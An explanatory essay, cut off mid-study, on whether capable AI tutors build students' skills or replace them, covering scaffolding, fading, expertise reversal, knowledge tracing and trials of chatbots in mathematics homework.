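# Can a far more capable AI tutor build human skill without replacing it?

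## What is the difference between helping someone learn and doing the work for them?

An AI tutor is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that its makers have instructed, trained or built into software to teach. A general-purpose chatbot runs on the same kind of model but has no instructions to teach, so it answers what the user asks. Students use both for their schoolwork. The strongest models can now do almost any exercise a school sets, so a student can easily complete an exercise without gaining any new ability. Learning science studies whether a helper that knows so much more than the learner can build the learner's own skill. Psychologists had developed many of the concepts for studying this question by the late 1970s, from watching adults teach small children to stack wooden blocks.

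Suppose a fifteen-year-old is asked to expand (x + 3)² and writes x² + 9, a common mistake. A helper could cross this out and write x² + 6x + 9 for the pupil to copy. Or the helper could draw a square with sides of length x + 3, cut it into four pieces with two straight lines, and ask for the area of each piece. The pupil then finds x² and 9, notices two rectangles of 3x missing from the first answer, and writes x² + 6x + 9. A teacher would give either page full marks. But if the pupil has to expand (x + 5)² without help a week later, they may well write x² + 25 if they copied the line, whereas they have a fair chance of getting it right if they worked from the drawing.

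Copying the answer is an example of bypassing, which is help that completes the task but removes the thinking the learner would have learned from. The drawing is an example of scaffolding, which is temporary help that lets a learner do a task they can't yet do alone, so that they can later do it without help.

### Scaffolding, contingency and fading

The term scaffolding comes from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), a study in which a tutor taught thirty children, aged three to five, to build a pyramid from 21 interlocking blocks. Few small children can do this unaided. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone, stepped in only when the child was stuck, and tried verbal help before touching the blocks. Wood, Bruner and Ross defined scaffolding as help that lets a child or novice achieve something "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts".

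They listed six things such a tutor does. The tutor wins the child's interest in the task (recruitment) and narrows the choices open at any moment (reduction in degrees of freedom). Wood (2021) recalls in *The Why?*, the text of a 2002 keynote address, that mothers did this by resting a hand over a block the child did not need yet. The tutor also keeps the child working towards the pyramid (direction maintenance), points out what matters, such as a block too small for its place (marking critical features), keeps frustration bearable (frustration control), and shows how a step should go (demonstration). Since demonstration is on the list, a tutor can show a learner the answer without doing the work for them, provided the learner still has something to work out from what was shown.

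The tutor's aim was for the child to learn, not just to finish a pyramid. *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998), a history of the idea, points out that the comparison with building sites fails here. A builder needs the same poles and planks again for a second, similar house, whereas a child who has had good scaffolding needs less of it for the next pyramid, because the child now understands the task differently. Scaffolding also has a precondition, which the original paper gives as "comprehension of the solution must precede production": a child has to recognise a proper pyramid before help in making one is any use. Likewise, the drawing of the square works only for a pupil who can see that the four pieces add up to the whole.

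Teachers often associate scaffolding with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky and his zone of proximal development. The 1976 paper did not mention Vygotsky, and Stone credits Cazden with making the connection explicit in 1979, but the two ideas are closely related. Vygotsky defined the zone as the distance between what a child can do when solving problems alone and what the child can do with guidance from an adult or a more able peer. Two children with equal scores when working alone can have quite different zones, and Vygotsky thought the upper level was more informative to a teacher than the lower one. The definition needs some care when the helper is very capable. If "guidance" includes supplying answers, any pupil with a good chatbot can reach university mathematics, so the zone is informative only when the learner does the part of the task that has to be learned. Even then, it marks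 what the learner might soon learn, not what they have already learned.

Wood and colleagues worked out a rule for how much help a tutor should give, called contingency, in which the tutor gives more help after the learner fails and less after the learner succeeds. Wood's scheme for the pyramid has five levels of help. At the lowest, the tutor says something general, such as "you have a go". The next levels are a specific suggestion, the same suggestion with pointing, a choice between two options, and finally a demonstration of the next step. *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes QUADRATIC, a program that applies the rule to algebra. It teaches 14- and 15-year-olds to expand (x + n)² using a divided square like the one above. If a pupil succeeds after a level 3 hint, the program's next hint is at level 2. If the pupil asks for more help instead,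 the next hint is at level 4.

The part of that rule that calls for less help leads to fading, in which the tutor withdraws help step by step as the learner becomes able to do without it. As help fades, the learner becomes responsible for deciding what to do and checking the result, as well as for carrying out the steps. A pupil who finds the right area whenever a tutor says "now find the area" still relies on the tutor to decide that the problem calls for areas and to notice when the result cannot be right.

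Contingency is a simple principle, but it is hard to practise. A tutor has to decide how much help to give, what to work on next and when to speak at all. Wood treats these as separate decisions and admits that nobody can say in advance how long to let a given learner struggle. QUADRATIC avoided the timing problem by waiting for the pupil to ask, as general-purpose chatbots do. Waiting has a drawback, because research on help seeking suggests that children who know less are also less likely to ask when they are in trouble, and less able to use the help they get.

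### When help never fades

Much of the help people use is permanent, and nobody objects to it. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) gives the examples of stairs, aeroplanes, and the visualisation software that scientists use to reason about the climate. No one expects the scientists to manage eventually without the software. Pea calls this distributed intelligence, because the ability belongs to the person and the tools together. On this account, support that never fades is a lasting division of labour between a person and a tool, rather than scaffolding.

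Pea does not think that dividing the work between person and tool is worse than helping the person learn to do it alone. Pea takes seriously the question of why support should "fade", or be gradually withdrawn, and at one point calls fading a "somewhat Puritanical" idea. Whether to fade depends on how likely the tool is to be missing when the person needs it, how much that would matter, and how much effort it takes to learn to work without it. With AI, it seems at least as important whether the person will have to judge the tool's work, because someone employed to catch an AI system's errors cannot rely on that same system to catch them.

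Confusing the two causes trouble. Pea complained that designers of educational software at the time called its features scaffolds but reported no evidence that anyone could later perform without them. He compared the students to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner.

### Measuring what a tutor adds

To avoid the Clever Hans mistake one needs two separate measurements. Assisted performance is how well someone does a task while the AI is available. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does such a task with the AI removed. The effect of a tutor on learning is then a difference between two unassisted scores:

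effect = (later unassisted score with tutoring) − (later unassisted score the same learner would have reached without the tutor)

The learner's score while using the tutor appears nowhere in this formula. Some invented numbers for a class show why that matters.

| Average score out of 100 | Class practises with the AI | Same class practises without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test at the start, no AI | 50 | 50 |
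| Practice problems | 90 | 60 |
| Later test, no AI | 58 | 65 |

The AI raises practice scores by 30 points, but its effect on learning is 58 − 65 = −7, because students score 58 after using it and would have scored 65 without it. Their teacher could still truthfully report that they improved after using the tutor, since they started at 50. The effect also depends on what students would have done instead. The same tutor might have a positive effect compared with no help and a negative one compared with an hour with a good textbook, so a reported effect means little unless the reader knows the alternative.

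Nobody can observe the right-hand column for a class that did use the AI. Researchers estimate it with a randomised trial, in which they let chance decide which learners get the tutor and then compare the two groups' average scores. If learners chose for themselves, the keener ones might choose the tutor, and their keenness would account for some of the difference in scores. Random assignment removes that bias, and big accidental differences between the groups are unlikely when the groups are large.

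Trials use different tests, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. If scores in the invented class have an SD of 14 points, a loss of 7 points is an effect of −0.5 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student who used the AI would score below about 69% of those who did not. The same 7-point loss would be a larger effect in a class whose scores were closer together.

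In the best-known experiment on contingency, published in 1978, David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton assigned 32 three-year-olds to four kinds of teaching with the pyramid, eight children to each. One group got contingent help. The others got only demonstrations, only verbal instruction, or a mechanical alternation between the most and least explicit help. When the children then worked alone, the contingent group did much better. According to the education writer Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the reported effects ran from 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. Even the smallest effect would put the average child in the contingent group above 99.9% of the children taught another way, which is hard to believe of any teaching method. Stone had earlier pointed out that the experimenters never tested how well the children could build before the lesson.

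In *What it takes to tutor* (2025), Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues repeated the 1978 experiment with 285 three-year-olds, having registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Children who received contingent help did no better than the others when they later worked alone. Hendrick reports that the three comparison groups scored much as they had in 1978, and that the difference lay in the original contingent group, whose eight children had attempted the task far more often than their later counterparts. Those eight may simply have been eager, which can easily happen by chance in a group that small.

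These results do not refute contingency itself, because tutors in both experiments kept to the rule only about 70% of the time, and Smit suspects that many three-year-olds could not pay attention to a shared task for long enough. Stone describes a 1993 experiment by Day and Cordon, with 32 American third graders in each group, in which children given calibrated help learned faster and maintained their learning better. Still, the rule has much weaker experimental support than its fame suggests, and most of the evidence on when to fade help has to come from elsewhere.

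The choice of test matters as much as the number of learners. An immediate test measures what learners remember straight after the lesson, including things they will soon forget, while a delayed test measures what they have retained. Practice that feels hard can lower scores on the day and raise them a month later, so the two tests can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. A transfer test measures success on problems that differ from those practised, and its results can differ from both of the others. A pupil who has memorised "x squared, 2nx, n squared" will pass any test on (x + n)², now or next month, but won't know how to start on (x + n)³, whereas a pupil who understood the divided square might think of dividing a cube.

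Wood and Wood gave 42 pupils short paper tests on (x + n)² before and after each of two sessions, and again about four weeks later. The pupils also went on to cubes and to (x − n)², where the program recorded how much help they asked for. Among pupils with similar prior knowledge, those who worked more slowly tended to score better on the paper tests. The correlation was modest (0.36) and does not establish that working slowly caused the learning, but it is a reason not to judge a tutor by how quickly students finish.

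### What "more capable" can mean

People who call an AI system vastly more capable than a student usually mean that it knows the subject better. A tutor can also be better at diagnosing what the pupil understands and where the thinking went wrong, and at choosing how to help. If a pupil expands (x + 3)² as x² + 9, a tutor who knows algebra sees that 6x is missing. To diagnose the error, the tutor has to find out whether the pupil believes that squaring a sum is the same as squaring each part, or merely slipped. The tutor also has to decide whether to draw a square with sides of length x + 3, suggest trying x = 1 (which gives 16 for the original expression and 10 for the pupil's answer), or say nothing for a minute.

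Someone can know how to do a task without being able to help another person learn it. Wood describes pairs of six-year-olds who had to decide whether they had enough money to buy something. In each pair, only one child knew how to count on from a ten-pence coin. One girl counted slowly aloud from ten, explained that the other coins were pennies, and then let her partner try. The next day he could count on by himself in a range of tasks. Other children knew the method just as well but seemed unable to adapt their help to what their partners were doing.

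*On Becoming a Tutor* (Wood, Wood and colleagues, 1995), however, found partial support for the idea that children who learn a task well also teach it better. This makes sense if the other tutoring skills depend on subject knowledge, since a tutor who does not know about the 6x cannot see that it is missing. But knowledge of how learners go wrong has to come from learners. Wood designed the pyramid task, worked on it with more than 600 children, and was still surprised by the ways new children found to build it.

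Greater knowledge may even make it harder for a tutor to hold back. Wood lists this self-inhibition among a tutor's main difficulties. After suggesting a step, the tutor must refrain from taking it so that the learner can show whether they can do it themselves. A tutor that can complete every step of every problem must hold back constantly, and a general-purpose chatbot has no instruction to do so.

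## How much help should a learner get, and when should it be withdrawn?

A tutor who always withheld help would also teach badly. Beginners who have to work everything out for themselves can spend a whole lesson on a few problems and learn little from them. The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why this happens and what teachers can do about it.

### Why worked examples help beginners

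The theory concerns two kinds of memory. Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about and can handle only a few items at a time. Long-term memory stores what the person has learned, in organised structures called schemas. A schema takes up only one place in working memory, however much it contains. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, gives the example of 25 × 25 × 4, which is much easier to calculate for someone who already knows that 25 × 4 is 100.

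Everything a learner has to think about puts a load on working memory. Intrinsic load is the thinking that the learning requires, such as seeing how one line of a solution follows from the one before. Extraneous load is mental effort that teaches nothing. Working memory is small and has to hold both, so a task with a lot of extraneous load leaves little room for learning.

Solving problems puts a lot of extraneous load on beginners, meaning mental effort that doesn't help them learn. To solve 3(x − 2) = x + 8, a pupil who hasn't learned how to approach such equations has to compare the equation with the goal of "x = something", look for a step that might bring them closer, and keep track of all this while trying it. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) explain that this strategy, called means-ends problem solving, uses up a novice's mental capacity but usually does little for understanding.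 The pupil may reach x = 7 and still not know how to start the next equation.

A worked example is a problem together with every step of its solution. It spares the pupil the search, so they can think about why each step is allowed. The tutor can then fade the example by leaving out one more step each time:

| Stage | What the tutor shows for 3(x − 2) = x + 8 | What the pupil does |
|---|---|---|
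| 1 | 3x − 6 = x + 8, then 2x = 14, then x = 7 | Explains why each step is allowed |
| 2 | 3x − 6 = x + 8, then 2x = 14 | Divides by 2 to get x = 7 |
| 3 | 3x − 6 = x + 8 | Collects the terms, then divides |
| 4 | Only the equation | Expands, collects and divides |

In a real lesson, each stage would use different numbers so that the pupil couldn't just remember the 7. The table shows backward fading, which removes the last step first. Forward fading starts with the first step. Reisslein and colleagues report that backward fading generally leads to better learning. This may be partly because a pupil at stage 2 has just read the two lines leading up to the step they have to take.

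Stage 1 contains the full answer, which a pupil can skim as easily as they could copy from a chatbot, so designers often ask the pupil to explain the steps.

### When guidance gets in the way

Once a pupil can manage stage 4, another worked example wastes their time and may do some harm. In experiments published from 1998 onwards, Kalyuga and colleagues found that aids such as worked examples and diagrams with built-in explanatory text helped beginners. But as learners learned more about the subject, the same aids often stopped helping, and sometimes led to worse results than materials without the extra text or steps. Kalyuga and colleagues called this the expertise reversal effect. The more knowledgeable learners also rated the fuller materials as harder work.

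The theory attributes this to the same limited working memory. An advanced learner already has a schema for the problem, and a printed solution makes them check their own method against someone else's. Kalyuga describes an experiment in which people read extracts from Shakespeare with or without a modern translation and notes after each line. Novices learned more with the notes, but Shakespeare experts did better without them. The experts could not help comparing the notes with their own interpretations, which distracted them from the text.

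The name "expertise reversal effect" is a little misleading. The reversal is in the ranking of the two teaching methods, not in anyone's expertise, and experts usually still outperform novices whichever materials they get. "Expertise" here also means something modest, such as being a few weeks ahead in algebra.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, learners with low prior knowledge did 0.505 SD better with more support, while those with high prior knowledge did 0.428 SD worse.

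These differences are large enough to matter to a teacher, but they are easy to miss. In a class with equal numbers of both kinds of learner, the two effects would nearly cancel, leaving an average benefit of about 0.04 SD. Researchers who looked only at the average might conclude that the amount of support makes no difference, even though the support had helped half the class and held back the other half.

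The meta-analysis does not give tutors a cutoff between low and high prior knowledge, because both knowledge and support vary by degree. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools, so the effect is best established for older students in technical subjects.

One remedy is to remove the support as the learner improves. Kalyuga describes research by Nückles and colleagues on university students who kept a journal about their psychology course. Prompts on what to write helped the students at first, but by the second half of the term the benefit had gone, and prompted students put in less effort than students who had never had prompts. In a second experiment, the researchers removed each prompt once a student was following it without difficulty. These students learned more than those whose prompts stayed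 until the end of term.

### The case for letting learners struggle

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, named this general problem the "assistance dilemma". Giving learners information saves them time and confusion, but withholding it lets them practise producing it themselves. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving* that researchers had long known this balance matters a great deal, but that theory at the time did not specify when a tutor should give information and when to withhold it.

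LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* sets out Koedinger and Aleven's proposal to find the best level of assistance for a given goal and state of knowledge. They did not think either side of the old argument between direct instruction and discovery learning would turn out to be right. Expertise reversal is part of the answer, since the best level falls as knowledge rises. But until someone measures this level for a particular skill, the proposal mostly restates the question in a more useful form.

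Two lines of research suggest that tutors tend to help too much. Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower or less accurate but improve later memory, such as spacing practice over days, mixing types of problems, or recalling a rule instead of rereading it. A tutor that judged its teaching by practice scores would remove these difficulties.

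In productive failure, a method developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur, students first attempt a problem that needs an idea nobody has taught them. Most fail, and the teacher explains the idea only afterwards. Supporters argue that the attempt makes students aware of what they do not know and lets them see why the standard method has the form it does. Cognitive load theorists argue that the explanation should come first, because searching for a solution overloads beginners.

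Experiments support both sides. Chen and Kalyuga (2019) reviewed studies that compared the two orders and suggested that the results may depend on the type of knowledge, how much the learner already knows, and how many elements the learner must keep in mind together. The last seems especially important. A pupil recalling the French word for "window" faces one small difficulty and can get feedback in a second. But a pupil meeting 3(x − 2) = x + 8 for the first time must handle the bracket, the two x terms and the goal all at once, and making that harder is unlikely to be desirable.

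The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. In productive failure, the teacher eventually explains the idea, so the method doesn't justify a tutor leaving learners to struggle without an explanation. It does count against giving the answer before the learner has tried anything.

### Fixed and adaptive fading

If the right amount of help depends on what the learner knows, a tutor who withdraws help at a pace suited to each learner should do better than one who follows a fixed schedule. Researchers tested this on tutoring software long before language models.

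Reisslein and colleagues taught 65 high school students in Phoenix, Arizona, to calculate the resistance of parallel circuits. The program had eight problems, each with three steps. The fixed version showed the first two problems worked out in full, then left one more step to the student after every two problems. In the adaptive version, students who got everything right had one more step to do in the next problem, and students who got a step wrong saw that step worked out next time.

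| Average result | Fixed fading | Adaptive fading |
|---|---|---|
| Test on familiar kinds of problem | 87 | 95 |
| Test on a new kind of problem (transfer) | 7 | 20 |
| Worked steps seen | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Steps attempted | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| Time spent practising | 18 min 10 s | 16 min 20 s |

Students with adaptive fading scored roughly 0.7 SD higher on familiar problems and 0.8 SD higher on transfer problems than students with fixed fading. Both groups attempted about the same number of steps, so the advantage probably came from when students got help rather than how much they practised. On familiar problems, only students with lower grades benefited, scoring 95 with adaptive fading and 77 with fixed fading. The others scored about 95 either way and had little room to improve. Even with adaptive fading, most students could not solve the transfer problems, which were of a new kind. Students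 took the test straight after the lesson, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered later.

Salden and colleagues did give students a delayed test. They used the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a Carnegie Mellon program that checks each step of a student's solution and gives hints on request. They compared three versions: one with no worked examples, one with fixed fading and one with adaptive fading. In all three, students had to name the theorem behind every step, including any the program had already worked out. In the adaptive version, the timing of the fading depended on these explanations.

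In a laboratory study of 57 German students in Freiburg, the adaptive group averaged 0.52 on the transfer test and each of the other groups averaged 0.41. A week later the averages were 0.49 and 0.38. Both differences are about 0.6 SD.

The experiment in a vocational school near Pittsburgh was messier. Only 20 of the 51 students who started took all three tests. The groups did equally well straight after the lessons. Three weeks later the adaptive-fading group scored 12.8 and the group without examples scored 8.1, but the researchers could not establish a difference between adaptive and fixed fading. Students in all three groups kept getting extra problems until they met the software's standard for mastery, which may have evened out their knowledge. The fixed schedule may also have been close to ideal.

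Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, summarise what appear to be the same two experiments as evidence that adaptive fading works better than fixed fading, and that fixed fading works better than problem solving without examples. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the 2008 figures. In the laboratory, fixed fading and problem solving had identical averages, and in the classroom, adaptive and fixed fading did not clearly differ. The 2008 results do support the narrower claim that adaptively faded examples are better than no examples.

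This is still a useful result, because the students without examples had good software helping them at every step. Sceptics had suggested that worked examples look good only when the alternative is leaving beginners on their own. In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues also compared faded examples with a standard Cognitive Tutor. In their first experiment, students with faded examples gained about as much procedural skill in less time.

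### How well the evidence holds up

Adaptive fading applies the contingency rule to the steps of a written solution, so these results seem at odds with *What it takes to tutor*, in which three-year-olds gained nothing from contingent help. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says that good scaffolding depends on timing and dosage, which a simple step-by-step plan does not capture.

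The two sets of results may both be right. Hendrick argues that the rule used with the blocks was too vague. It assumed that physical help is always more help than talk, although an adult who dictates every move may exert more control than one who points at a block. It also left unclear whether a shy child who had not started yet should count as failing. Circuit and geometry problems avoid most of this vagueness because an answer is right or wrong, and a step with its solution shown is plainly more help than a blank one. Perhaps the rule works when a tutor can recognise failure reliably and knows which kind of help is greater. A direct test of this, with learners of the same age on both kinds of task, would be useful.

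The fading trials may also have been too small. Each had 51 to 65 learners, and Reisslein and colleagues had only enough students to detect a large effect. When trials this small find a difference, they tend to exaggerate it. Effects of 0.6 to 0.8 SD are far more believable than those from the 1978 block experiment, but they too might shrink in a larger trial.

The evidence on hints is weaker still. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) describes a 1995 experiment that randomly assigned students to different versions of a Cognitive Tutor. Those who could ask for hints finished the lesson faster, but the experimenters found no effect on learning. In *Does help help?* (2008), Beck, Chang and colleagues analysed a children's reading program with three methods and got contradictory results. Two methods suggested that help did harm. The third, which estimated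 each child's knowledge along with the effects of help, suggested that help made the current attempt easier and also taught the child something lasting. Beck and colleagues trust the third method most. Children tend to need help with the words they know least, so a simple comparison can make help look harmful.

### How software decides when to fade

To reduce help at the right time, a tutor needs to estimate what the learner can do alone. Cognitive Tutors do this with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in *Knowledge tracing* (1994). The method treats a subject as a collection of small skills, such as "divide both sides by the number in front of x". For each skill, the program stores the probability that the student has mastered it and updates it after every attempt.

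Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, explain that the calculation needs four numbers for each skill:

- the chance that the student had mastered it before starting (*m*);
- the chance of a slip, which is a wrong answer from a student who has mastered it (*s*);
- the chance of a lucky guess, which is a right answer from a student who has not (*g*);
- the chance that a student who has not mastered it will do so at each attempt (*t*).

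A right answer could come from a student with mastery who did not slip, or from a student without mastery who guessed. Bayes' rule gives the share of right answers that come from students with mastery:

mastery after a right answer = m(1 − s) ÷ (m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior chance of mastery is 0.3, the chance of a slip is 0.1 and the chance of a guess is 0.2. If the student gets a step right without help, the top of the fraction is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the bottom is 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The estimated chance of mastery rises from 0.30 to 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

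Now suppose the student first sees a hint so strong that 90% of students without mastery would get the step right. The bottom of the fraction becomes 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.90, so the estimate stays at 0.27 ÷ 0.90 = 0.30. A wrong answer would not change the estimate either, because with this hint students with and without mastery both get the step wrong 10% of the time.

| Illustration: estimate of mastery, starting from 0.30 | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
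|---|---|---|
| Without help | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| With a very strong hint | 0.30 | 0.30 |

So heavy help leaves a tutor without the evidence it needs to decide when to withdraw that help. If the program ignored the hint and treated the answer as the student's own, its estimate would jump to 0.66 and it might withdraw help far too early. If it took the hint into account, it would have no evidence that the student was ready for less help.

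The fourth number makes this worse. After each attempt the program adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill, whether the answer was right or wrong:

new estimate = old estimate + (1 − old estimate) × t

If *t* is 0.1, nine steps with the very strong hint raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.73, even though the student's answers give no evidence of mastery. *BEAGLE* (2026), which describes a program that simulates students, uses a *t* of 0.25, so three such steps would be enough to pass 0.7. The increase comes entirely from the assumption that practice teaches at a constant rate. If the hints are so strong that the student no longer has to think, that assumption is false and the estimate will indicate mastery the student doesn't have.

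Salden and colleagues had their tutor fade a worked step when the estimate reached 0.7 and bring it back if the estimate fell below 0.5. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a single mistake from switching the help on and off. Corbett and colleagues set a stricter standard, 0.95, before students could move on to new material. In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (2025), Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues studied 543 students who used Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. Students who ended one lesson at 0.98 or above did better in the next than those who ended between 0.95 and 0.98, by about four percentage points after adjustment for differences between students and lessons. However, a higher threshold may mean that students spend a lot of time practising what they already know. Zhang and colleagues also note that newer methods predict students' answers better, but that many tutors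 still use Bayesian knowledge tracing because teachers can understand its estimates.

No choice of threshold solves the problem of hints, because a correct answer given after a hint is weaker evidence that the student knows the material. A partial remedy is to give such answers less credit. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022) describes a logic tutor that halves the credit, based on an earlier finding that students who had received help on a step were about half as likely to know the concept already. Halving is crude, since a gentle reminder and a full solution are very different kinds of help, but it is better than giving full credit.

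The geometry tutor in Freiburg could show a student the value of an angle and still get some evidence of what the student knew from whether they named the right theorem, because it had helped with only one part of the step. A tutor that helps with every part has to stop now and then, even if the learner would like more help, to find out what the learner can do alone.

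## Do students learn less when a chatbot will give them the answer?

In the trials of adaptive fading, a rule in the software determined when a student saw a worked step. A general-purpose chatbot has no such rule, so students can ask for the full solution before trying anything. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. In an early, widely quoted experiment, students who practised with a chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who had only their books. Other researchers have since found that students given unrestricted chatbots learned more.

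### The Turkish experiment

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Hamsa Bastani says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* that many teachers were struggling with students who copied their homework answers, and worried about how this affected the students' skills.

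About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, which covered roughly 15% of the term's maths. In each session the teacher went over a topic and solved an example on the board, and then the students practised. Finally they took an exam without books or laptops, in which each problem closely matched a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

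The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its hidden instructions were to tutor students but also to follow their instructions carefully, so a student could simply tell it to give the answer. The last group had a version that gave hints.

In one practice problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot would typically give a full solution to students who asked for the answer. The hint-giving version's instructions included the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, the steps, and some likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. It was told to ask what the student had done so far, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution.

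| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 65 | 32 |

Compared with books and notes, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving one by 127%. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group with only books, and the hint group scored about the same as the books group. Because exam scores were low and varied a lot, the 17% drop was smaller than it sounds, at 5 points out of 100, or about 0.2 SD.

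The loss looks very much like bypassing, with students copying GPT-4's answers without learning any method. Another possibility is that GPT-4 may have taught them wrong methods, since it got these problems right only 51% of the time. In that case, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence of this. They also found that GPT-4's arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although high-school students who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic slips. The chat logs also suggest copying, since the most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?"

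Newspapers and broadcasters soon covered the result. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reported that the researchers had chosen their original title with parents and educators in mind. The journal version has a narrower title, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which is fairer because only the plain chatbot did harm. The hint-giving chatbot more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who used a textbook. Alp Sungu, another of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026) that they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions, in one school and one subject.

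### When the answers are always right

The plain chatbot in the Turkish study was wrong half the time, while today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, so it is a poor guide to what students use now. The study provides only limited evidence about the effect of a more accurate chatbot. On problems where the plain chatbot never erred, the researchers estimated an exam loss of about 3.5 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no loss. The hint-giving version also had the correct solutions, so its advantage over the plain chatbot may have come partly from accuracy and not only from holding back answers.

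In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited American participants online and gave half of them GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot was preloaded with the solution to each problem, and participants could get it by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 fraction problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. A third trial used reading comprehension questions instead. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

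| Final three problems, without AI | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first trial. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by asking the AI. The AI group kept some weak participants who would have been dropped from the other group. In the second trial, the check came before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.2 SD. The difference in skipping in that trial was small enough to be due to chance. The reading trial found a clear difference in skipping, but it had only 168 participants.

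So accurate answers can still leave people worse at the next few problems, but this doesn't show that they learn less. Most adults learned fractions years ago, and those without AI had just warmed up on a dozen problems. Liu and colleagues tested everyone within minutes, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted until the next day. They suggest that AI makes people expect problems to take seconds, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. A more mundane explanation is that people were annoyed to lose their help halfway through and had no financial reason to carry on.

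In the second trial, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and those who had not used the AI solved 89%. These results don't prove that asking for answers lowered people's scores. Those who ignored the AI had practised under almost the same conditions as the group that never had it, but that group solved only 77%. The 12-point difference is probably due to the kind of person who chooses not to use the AI. Differences between people could also explain much of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints, although they had all done about equally well on an easy test at the start.

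### Thirty months of homework

Finding out what happens when students use AI for their homework all year takes more than a single session. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for 30 months. The students found chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek on their own, and the proportion who used one rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. That month the students reported when they had started, and the researchers compared these dates with school records of homework and exams.

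Since students started at different times, the researchers could use a method known as a staggered difference-in-differences design. For everyone who started in a given month, it compares the change in their scores with the change among students who never started:

effect = (adopters' later score − adopters' score just before starting) − (change in never-adopters' score over the same months)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that students who start using AI in January score 102 in December and 83 in June, while students who never use it go from 100 to 101. The effect is (83 − 102) − (101 − 100) = −20 points. The AI users' 2-point head start doesn't affect this result, because the calculation uses only changes in scores. A harder exam in June wouldn't affect it either if it lowered both groups' scores equally. The calculation assumes that without AI, both groups' scores would have changed by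 the same amount.

Six months after students started using a chatbot, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

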